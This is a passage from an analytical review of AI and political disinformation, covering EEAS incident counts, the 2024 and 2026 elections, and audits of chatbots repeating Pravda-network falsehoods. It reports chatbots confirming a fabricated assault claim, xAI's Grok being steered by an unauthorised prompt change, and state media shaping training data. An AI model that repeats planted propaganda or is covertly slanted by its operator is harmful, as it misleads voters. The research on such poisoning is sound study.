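Reactions can also be a poor guide to exposure. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, had published more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and collected 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount the view count because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Their suspicion is reasonable, since operators can buy views, but plenty of people watch videos without commenting, and nobody outside YouTube can say how many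 of the 120 million views were real.

CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference judged that the operation had very high visibility, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. Both can be true if a politician or newspaper repeats a story without linking to the fake site. The yacht story spread in much this way, so counting likes on DCWeekly's own posts would have missed most of its spread.

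### What an "AI incident" is

The most widely quoted count comes from the European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). It covers foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for manipulative conduct by foreign actors. The EEAS (2026) detected 540 incidents in 2025, of which 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024.

An incident is an action by one or more actors who pursue a specific objective and intend to deceive. It usually consists of many posts, articles or videos. The 540 incidents contained about 43,000 of these, or roughly 80 each. AI may have produced the content or helped distribute it. The headline figure doesn't distinguish an incident that AI largely produced from one with a single AI-made picture, and it doesn't reflect how many people saw the content.

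Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the foreword that the use of AI has increased exponentially, but two annual figures can't show exponential growth. AI use almost certainly rose, though analysts may also have become better at spotting it. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective and leaves out some regions and languages. X accounted for 88% of the content, partly because its data is easier to obtain than that of most large platforms.

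The body of the report is much calmer in tone than the foreword. The EEAS describes much of the AI material as low in quality and says average viewers could easily recognise the AI videos of two prominent Russian operations as fake. This fits Graphika's findings, but the two organisations studied some of the same operations, so their findings are not independent.

Such counts are also easy to misread. In *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026), a summary of the EEAS report, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service describes all 540 incidents as involving AI, nearly four times the real number.

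### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI did not do the serious damage many experts had predicted, and that people had overestimated the threat. It argues that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more.

Their main reason is that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool. Voters bring long-standing party loyalties, group identities and material interests to an election, and they mostly get information from sources they already trust. New material also competes with everything else in a US election cycle that cost more than $15 billion. Simon and Altay also doubt that AI can make up for this by tailoring messages, because personalised messages have added little in experiments, and campaigns have made limited use of them.

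Most of this argument comes from research that is older than generative AI, and Simon, Altay and others had already made a version of it in 2023. They deserve credit for the forecast, but it also means that they use 2024 mainly to show that their prediction came true, not as a source of new measurements of how AI content affected voters.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy collect reports from AI companies, which reached similar conclusions from their own records. Anthropic reported that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of its models' use in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Meta judged that any impact from generative AI on its platforms was modest. Its image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of American politicians, and ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 in the month before the vote. These numbers show plenty of demand for such images, but many of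 the requests may have been jokes, and people who really wanted a fake could have used another tool.

In December 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an analysis of 78 election deepfakes from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. They saw no intent to deceive in about half of the cases, such as when campaigns used AI to translate a candidate's speech. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

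That supports Simon and Altay on whether AI gave deceivers something they couldn't otherwise have had, but it is less useful for judging impact. A public database mostly contains fakes that journalists noticed, so it will miss a cloned voice in a private phone call or a clip in a closed WhatsApp group. And 78 cheap fakes could in principle do more harm than 78 expensive ones, if the low price draws in people who otherwise wouldn't have bothered to make them.

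More generally, it is hard to infer safety from a quiet year. Researchers would probably miss a shift as small as the 0.2 points in the slanted-assistant example. Their failure to detect an effect in 2024 therefore rules out the "tech-enabled Armageddon" that one forecast imagined, but not effects large enough to decide a close race. The models have also changed. The large experiments on persuasive chatbots, and video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, mostly came after these elections.

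### Romania's annulled vote

People who think AI has already overturned an election often point to Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been well behind in the polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Ten days later the president declassified intelligence reports alleging that a network of coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers had promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The reports also described cyberattacks on election systems and suggested that a foreign state was involved. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

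The court's reasons included undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, which is probably why the case turns up in discussions of AI. But the declassified reports were mainly about coordinated accounts and payments to influencers, both of which were possible before generative models existed. TikTok's recommendation system, which spread the videos, is also a form of AI, but it selects content rather than generating it.

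The published evidence for Russian direction was also thin. The Romanian news outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's competitors, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, cautioned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. There is good reason to think someone manipulated TikTok in Georgescu's favour, but nobody has shown how many votes this won him or that generative AI played a significant part in the manipulation.

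### Moldova, and fakes that don't pretend

Russian operators used generative AI in Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Moldova was a target in 94 of the 540 incidents the EEAS documented, and the EEAS singles out the election for AI videos that impersonated specific people. Graphika saw TikTok and X accounts from a Russian-aligned operation spreading AI cartoons and altered videos that accused President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption. This material did not appear to gain traction beyond the operation's accounts and others that regularly amplify them.

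Sandu's party kept its majority. The result proves little by itself, because Russia's efforts went well beyond AI videos and the party might have won by more without them. But together with the low engagement, it suggests that these videos were a minor factor.

Domestic campaigns often use AI more openly because they have less reason to hide it. *Generative Propaganda*, which shares its main title with Wack and colleagues' paper, is based on interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in India and Taiwan. It classifies AI propaganda by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and they often made the AI obvious to reduce the risk of legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

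An obvious fake can still influence people. A cartoon, for example, persuades nobody that the event it shows took place, but it may leave viewers with an unflattering impression of a politician. Tests of whether viewers can recognise a deepfake don't measure this effect.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns adopted AI advertising quickly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university-based group that tracks political ads, published a first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May and an update in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* in September (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) give figures for October. Deck (2026) reports the post-election total from Poynter, a journalism organisation,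 in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican or allied share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | Not given | Over 70% |
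| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

The spending figures are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, including ads that AI only partly enhanced. The $187 million is therefore not a measure of what campaigns spent on AI or on deepfakes. It is less than 3% of all ad spending, which had already passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

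The project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff look for signs of AI. It calls the result an undercount, since no federal rule requires a label and good AI footage may go unnoticed. The method probably also makes sponsors look more open about using AI than they are, because ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find.

Deck notes that spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 cycle. That would put the 2024 total at around $60,000, which is so low that it probably reflects how few AI ads anyone identified at the time as well as how few there were. The growth between May and October 2026 is more reliable because the same group counted the ads. But the group would have found more AI ads as the election approached even if the share of ads using AI had stayed the same.

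### Politicians' own fakes

Candidates posted some of the content themselves. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, then running in the Republican primary for a US Senate seat in Texas, posted an AI-generated video of his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Paxton presented it as a new ad about Cornyn's closeness to "liberal lunatics". The dance illustrated that accusation, and Crockett's campaign answered it by saying that most voters like bipartisanship.

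Other ads were more likely to confuse viewers. PolitiFact describes six by Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democrat who went on to win that seat, speaks invented lines. Some viewers would have taken the scenes as satire and others as footage. A disclaimer might help the second group, but in the experiments with deepfake confessions, many people who knew a video was fake still relied on it.

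### Chatbots and voters

There is much less evidence of campaigns using chatbots to persuade voters, the method that did so well in experiments. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, and to scan social media for changes in opinion. One operative described AI agents that would phone voters and try to persuade them, but said these were still to come. Democrats were slower to adopt AI, partly because of worries about privacy and jobs.

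Simulated voters and social media scans may have affected the campaign more than the visible AI ads did. These tools help a campaign decide what to say and to whom, and the final message could be an ordinary ad with real footage, which a count of AI ads would not include.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The earlier worked example of a slanted assistant assumed that 30% of voters would ask it about the election. Using 8% instead reduces the estimated shift, before any opposition, from 0.30 points to 0.08.

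The 8% may be too low for this purpose, because a person who asks a chatbot why rents are so high might not think of that as election information, even though the answer could affect their vote. Bode and Groome also report research by Jonathan Nagler, who found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. Most asked for facts, and far fewer asked for a judgement such as whom to vote for. A chatbot has little chance to change the politics of someone who only asks when the polls close, though a wrong answer could cause them to miss the vote.

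### Verdicts after the midterms

Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

The conclusion in Javaid's title is plausible because political ads of any kind usually have little effect, but the election results are weak evidence for it. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms, and the Republicans might have lost a few more without the ads. If they had won, the same reasoning would have made AI ads look powerful.

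Others worry more about trust than about votes. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios, for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that the American public trusts elite institutions less and less as judges of truth, and that AI makes this worse. Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI content about elections and its possible effect on public trust in the process. These are informed opinions about a slow change, and trust was already falling before campaigns ran AI ads.

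### Why nobody has isolated the effect of AI

AI's effect is hard to measure partly because researchers have to decide what to compare. Suppose a campaign shows an AI ad to a million people. Comparing them with similar people who saw no ad would measure the effect of the ad. To measure the effect of using AI, researchers would need a third group that saw the same message with actors or ordinary footage. If that version worked equally well, AI would not have made the ad more effective, but it might still have changed the election if it saved the campaign money that was then spent on reaching more voters.

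Campaigns also spend most on ads in close or threatened seats. In 2026, Republicans could therefore easily have lost more often in races with many AI ads than in races with few, even if each ad gained votes. Researchers comparing these races can adjust for polls, past results and money, but a campaign often knows something about a race that the data don't contain.

Researchers also don't know who saw AI-generated content. Around 70% of the identified AI ads had no disclaimer, and much AI content spreads as ordinary posts or private messages. Surveying voters helps little, because people who can't recognise AI video can't report having watched it. Platforms have better records of what each user saw, but they would still have to work out which items were AI-generated.

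Random assignment would solve many of these problems. Allcott and colleagues used it when they removed political ads from some people's feeds in 2020. Simon and Altay describe a larger experiment, an eight-month social media advertising campaign that covered 2 million persuadable voters. The ads had small effects on turnout that were distinguishable from zero. A campaign could randomly assign voters to see either an AI version or a conventional version of its ads, but the difference between the two versions will usually be smaller than the effect of either, so the test would need even more people. Campaigns also have good reason to keep the results of such tests from their rivals.

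An experiment that compares people who saw an ad with people who didn't would miss any effect that reaches everyone, even if it were perfectly run. If AI fakes make the whole country more doubtful of genuine video, both groups become more doubtful and the comparison shows no difference.

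## Tests of chatbots as carriers of propaganda

A chatbot can repeat a false story when someone asks about the news, and its answer may not show where the story came from. Researchers have measured how often chatbots repeat falsehoods by asking them about known ones. The share of false answers ranged from about one in twenty to one in three, partly because the researchers asked very different questions.

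### Two routes into an answer

False content can enter an answer through the model's training data. AI companies copy huge numbers of web pages, filter them and train a model on what remains, so the model may learn to repeat a claim that appears on enough pages. This usually takes months, and one article has very little influence among billions of others. But *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model.

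Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers much faster through live web search. Many chatbots turn a user's question into search terms, retrieve some pages and add their text to the model's input, so the answer is based partly on those pages. An article published an hour ago can affect the answer, though its influence may end as soon as the search returns better pages.

Search works badly in a data void, a topic on which little reliable information exists yet. Anyone who asks whether American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine will find many articles debunking the claim. But a search for an accusation invented this morning may find only the accusation, because no journalist has had time to investigate. The propagandist then has no reliable source to outrank, and the model has learned nothing about the accusation in training that might contradict it.

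### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a likely AI-generated video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. A man in the video claimed to be a former student and falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. Talarico had taught at the San Antonio school named in the post.

The account used the name of a real former student. A reporter phoned him the next day for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said that the man in the video wasn't him, that someone had probably used pictures from his Facebook account, and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him. A detection tool rated the footage more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but such tools make mistakes, so the former student's denial is stronger evidence.

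The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, adds that 15 bots shared it at once and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan, but this would be a normal way to launch such a video.

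Graphika and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false story. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results, did the same and cited pages that didn't mention the allegation.

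This was an almost complete data void. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News that day, it found no report on the claim from an established outlet. The claim almost certainly reached the chatbots' answers through live search, since companies don't retrain their models overnight.

In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. There is no published evidence for this. Nobody has reported how many people asked chatbots about Talarico that morning, and most of those who did had probably already heard the accusation. The more likely harm is that someone who doubted the video asked a chatbot about it and received what looked like confirmation.

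Brandt also notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. Google and Microsoft had both announced in September safeguards for the midterms, but these evidently didn't cover this case.

### The Pravda network

Other operators may be targeting chatbots deliberately. The Pravda network is a group of websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in machine translation. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports that the network had at least 150 domains in 46 languages, and cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that it publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. By 2026 it had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39.

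Researchers suspect LLM grooming because the network produces far more than human readers seem to want. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the making of a language model, treats flooding training data as the network's apparent main purpose. The model's developers filtered out the network's sites, along with other outlets under EU sanctions. But this motive is inferred, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and other critics of the grooming theory point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which publishing a very large number of articles would also help them do.

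A rough calculation suggests that grooming is more plausible in small languages than in English. Spread evenly over 46 languages, 3.6 million articles a year come to about 78,000 per language. The Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset that Waight and colleagues examined, contains about 190 million documents, so 78,000 more would make up 0.04% of it. In a language with only a million documents, they would make up more than 7%. Filters would remove many of the articles as duplicates.

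The network can also gain credibility from other sites' reputations. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that Wikipedia articles increasingly cite the network as a legitimate source. This could affect both chatbots' training and their web searches, because AI companies rely heavily on Wikipedia.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, and that the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Many later warnings about LLM grooming rely on this result.

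### How the questions change the result

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found far fewer problems in a test of their own (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions in Britain and Switzerland, and requested an explanation and sources. They asked each question four times per chatbot in each country, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

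The researchers used three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that news outlets had debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit, such as Zelensky banning the social network Truth Social | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories, such as the Pentagon running 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

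An audit that used only well-known claims would have found no citations of Pravda sites, while one that used only obscure claims would have found them in one answer out of eight. The results varied even more by chatbot. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations, citing a Pravda site in 35% of its answers to the last two kinds of question, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited one.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

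But the choice of topics can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions taken from NewsGuard, the rate on those questions would be 13%, well below a third. Differences in wording, counting rules and the selection of chatbots presumably explain the rest. NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or scoring method, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each contributed.

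The data-void explanation also fits the citations better than the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers without citing the network once, so it must have taken the claims from other pages or its training data, or guessed. The researchers think guessing is unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions, but one would also expect this if the chatbots had learned from similar training data.

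The grooming and data-void explanations are also compatible, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids even if nobody planned it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator who wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. That is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but those intentions make little difference to a user who gets a false answer.

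One of NewsGuard's more recent findings shows how specific the claims can be. A made-up Human Rights Watch report supposedly found that 450 Ukrainians fleeing the draft were dying each month while crossing the Tisza River into Hungary. Eleven Pravda sites spread the claim, and Anthropic's Claude repeated it, according to Decode39. Few other pages are likely to discuss a made-up figure for one river. Ukrainian officials had said in March 2026 that a total of 70 people had died while illegally crossing the country's borders since February 2022.

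### Later tests of false claims

In a 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Each question assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (7%).

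Ordinary search engines failed 18 times out of 120 (15%), even under a lenient standard. NPR counted a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) also reports that the AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failures" still gave useful context.

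| Test | What it covered | AI tools | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 10 | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about pro-Kremlin claims | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims on controversial news topics | 11 | More than 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions based on foreign propaganda | 6 | 7% |

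The drop from 28% to 7% doesn't show that chatbots improved that much in seven months, because the questions, the tools and the definition of failure all changed. NewsGuard helped design three of these tests, which produced both high and low rates. It also sells data on unreliable sources to technology companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

Chatbots can be better at rejecting false claims that fact-checkers have already covered. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent falsehoods, which also get more news coverage, so the fact-checks themselves may explain only part of the difference.

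Citations protect readers less than they seem to. According to Abu-Fadel, another group of researchers found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. In the NPR test, Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

In July 2026, researchers were still finding chatbot answers that cited a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Avoiding known propaganda sites would help only partly, because propaganda also appears on respectable sites. *SWARM* (2026) examined search results for Russian propaganda narratives and found 251 pages that supported one but weren't on a blocklist. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments,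 international organisations or fact-checkers.

None of these tests measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce one. Suppose one in a thousand political questions concerns an obscure falsehood of this kind. Even at NewsGuard's highest failure rate, about one political question in 3,000 would then get such a false answer. AI companies could calculate the real figure from their records, but they haven't published it.

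### Questions about voting

Most voters who consult a chatbot about an election have simpler questions, such as when the polls close. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI Overviews on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, although some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI Overview.

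The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested six chatbots on election falsehoods. Its researcher Mark Krass found that they did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. This is consistent with the results on data voids, because journalists and officials have spent years debunking the best-known conspiracy theories about American elections. The finding is weaker evidence of how chatbots would handle a rumour that starts on the morning of the vote.

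Surveys suggest that relatively few people were at risk from such errors in 2026. In a Pew survey, 8% of American adults, or roughly 21 million people, said they had used a chatbot for election information. If each of them asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5% to 8% would produce 1 million to 1.7 million wrong answers. The true number could be much lower, since many people probably asked about candidates instead. Not every wrong answer would stop someone from voting.

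The supply of reliable information may also be shrinking. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says the federal government has cut its support for election officials, including its efforts to spread accurate information about voting. If local offices can't make up for this, chatbots will have fewer accurate pages about voting to draw on.

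### Control by owners and governments

A company that runs a chatbot can change its answers without planting anything online, by altering the model's post-training or editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic.

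People noticed because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If it had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much more trouble noticing. Such a change can reach every user at once, and experiments with slanted chatbots suggest it could move opinions even among people who recognise the slant.

Governments can pressure companies under their authority. Waight and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. They tested whether governments also influence models they don't regulate, by controlling the media those models learn from.

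The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected for an official app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before it entered the dataset.

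Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

The researchers then gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same number of articles would have in ordinary training, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and the new articles came at the end of its training. But it shows that scripted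 news can change a model's answers, which the phrase tests alone couldn't show.

Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Commercial models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. In a later version covering 38 countries, described by Good Authority, they asked GPT-5.5 the same political questions in each country's language and in English, and found the same pattern.

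This comparison is a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their studies could have a more innocent explanation. A chatbot might, for instance, infer from the language where a user lives and tailor its answer to what that person is likely to want to hear. They argue that state influence on training data best fits the six studies taken together, and the Llama experiment makes that plausible. They also think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional, although governments now have a reason to seek it. For now, it probably affects a government's own citizens more than foreigners, because they are most likely to ask questions in the language its media use.

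## How security institutions frame the threat, and their critics

State-scripted news in training data may mainly affect a government's own citizens, but Western security institutions worry mostly about foreign governments manipulating Western public opinion. Their warnings influence laws, budgets and news coverage, but are harder to check than an experiment because much of the evidence is secret.

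### How to read a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a written judgement about what an adversary wants, what it can do and what it may do next. Intelligence analysts base it on intercepted messages, human sources, reports from allies and companies, and public material. The version they publish usually gives the conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence, which could expose their sources.

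American agencies partly make up for this by assigning standard ranges to words for probability. "Likely" and "probably" mean a chance of 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Analysts may add a confidence level, which describes how good their information is. They can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

The *Annual Threat Assessment* of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) uses terms of probability, as when it says Moscow "almost certainly" remains confident of winning in Ukraine, but it gives no confidence levels and rarely explains what a judgement is based on. Its main statement about Russian covert influence has no probability attached. It lists disinformation and influence operations, alongside cyberattacks and sabotage, among Russia's "gray zone" tools, meaning hostile methods short of open war. The agencies evidently believe that Russia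 runs such operations, but the list does not show how many people they reach or whether they work.

Other institutions rely on public sources. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), based in Helsinki, serves 35 states, the EU and NATO. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) combines desk research with discussions at an expert workshop. Readers can follow the footnotes, but many cite the same few sources, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Graphika and earlier US threat assessments. If a government, a research centre and a newspaper all warn about one operation, they may all be relying on a single company's report.

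Conclusions can also be less cautious than the sources behind them. Because Wikipedia articles and chatbots have cited the Pravda network, Hanhijärvi infers that the network has successfully manipulated models' training data. But the chatbots' citations could also have come from live search. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, describes a larger test in which chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. This test also shows what the chatbots answered, but not how the falsehoods got into their answers.

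### American warnings about the 2026 midterms

US law defines foreign malign influence as a hostile effort by or for a foreign government to influence American policy, elections or public opinion, openly or covertly. Officials usually distinguish it from election interference, by which they mean attacks on the voting process itself, such as hacking voter rolls or changing vote counts.

The 2026 assessment has no section on foreign influence in elections. It discusses AI at greater length than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), but mainly as a factor in combat and in competition with China. Where it notes that generative AI can produce realistic video and audio, it does not mention propaganda. In 2024, by contrast, a senior State Department official told Congress that such tools would lower the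 barrier to election interference. The longest passage on propaganda in the 2026 edition concerns jihadist groups, which the agencies say have turned from large attacks to inspiring individuals in the West.

At a Senate hearing on 18 March, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the security assessment was the first since 2017 to leave out foreign election threats. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, defended the omission, according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. Landay's Reuters report opens by saying that the agencies had identified no foreign threat to the midterms, but then says only that Gabbard "did not cite" one. The two claims differ, since an assessment might omit a threat because analysts looked and found nothing, or because someone decided not to mention it.

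NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a September *New York Times* report, which said recent classified assessments had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign. Officials added that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

Congress received another classified assessment in October, which Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, described to reporters. According to Matishak's *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026), the assessment found Russian efforts to harm the Democrats and voters' confidence, and influence efforts by China, Iran and North Korea, but no attempt to hack election systems or tamper with votes. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that, according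 to the assessment, Moscow was using AI tools, and that the two lawmakers thought Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine.

These accounts are good evidence that a Russian campaign existed, because outside researchers found some of its videos themselves. They are much weaker evidence of its size or effect. The public knows about the classified documents only from anonymous officials, who may all have read the same papers, and from two politicians in the party Russia was mainly attacking. Some of the reporting is also less certain than its headlines. Drozdiak's title says Russia, China and Iran are harnessing AI for midterm disinformation, but the article says it wasn't clear whether they were yet using generative AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms.

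### FIMI, hybrid threats and cognitive warfare

European institutions use different terms, which affect what they look for. The EU's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a mostly legal pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that threatens or could harm political processes. Because the definition concerns behaviour, officials can object to a network of fake accounts without proving that every post is false. This helps when the posts are opinions or selective accounts of true events, but officials must still judge what is manipulative and what could do harm.

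The wider term "hybrid threats" covers states that combine disinformation with sabotage, cyberattacks, economic pressure and other methods, usually while avoiding open war. The Soufan Center describes how people working for Russian intelligence painted antisemitic graffiti around Paris, and thousands of bot accounts then spread pictures of it. An experiment that tested only the posts would miss the fear that the graffiti caused. But a term this broad makes it easy to treat any hostile act as part of a larger plan, a claim that is hard to disprove.

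Hanhijärvi calls AI a "force multiplier" but concludes that it has so far only added to older Russian methods and has yet to transform Chinese ones. Most of the AI-assisted operations examined in the paper reached few real users. Hanhijärvi still argues that the volume and aggressiveness of Russian campaigns give them considerable potential to influence societies, though this is a forecast.

NATO planners prefer the term "cognitive warfare" for attacks aimed at how a population perceives, reasons and decides. The concept also includes protecting the alliance's own people from such attacks. It covers much more than persuasion, since an adversary might gain by confusing leaders or slowing their decisions. The EU's Kaja Kallas said in March 2026 that AI had taken cognitive warfare "to the next level", according to Defense One.

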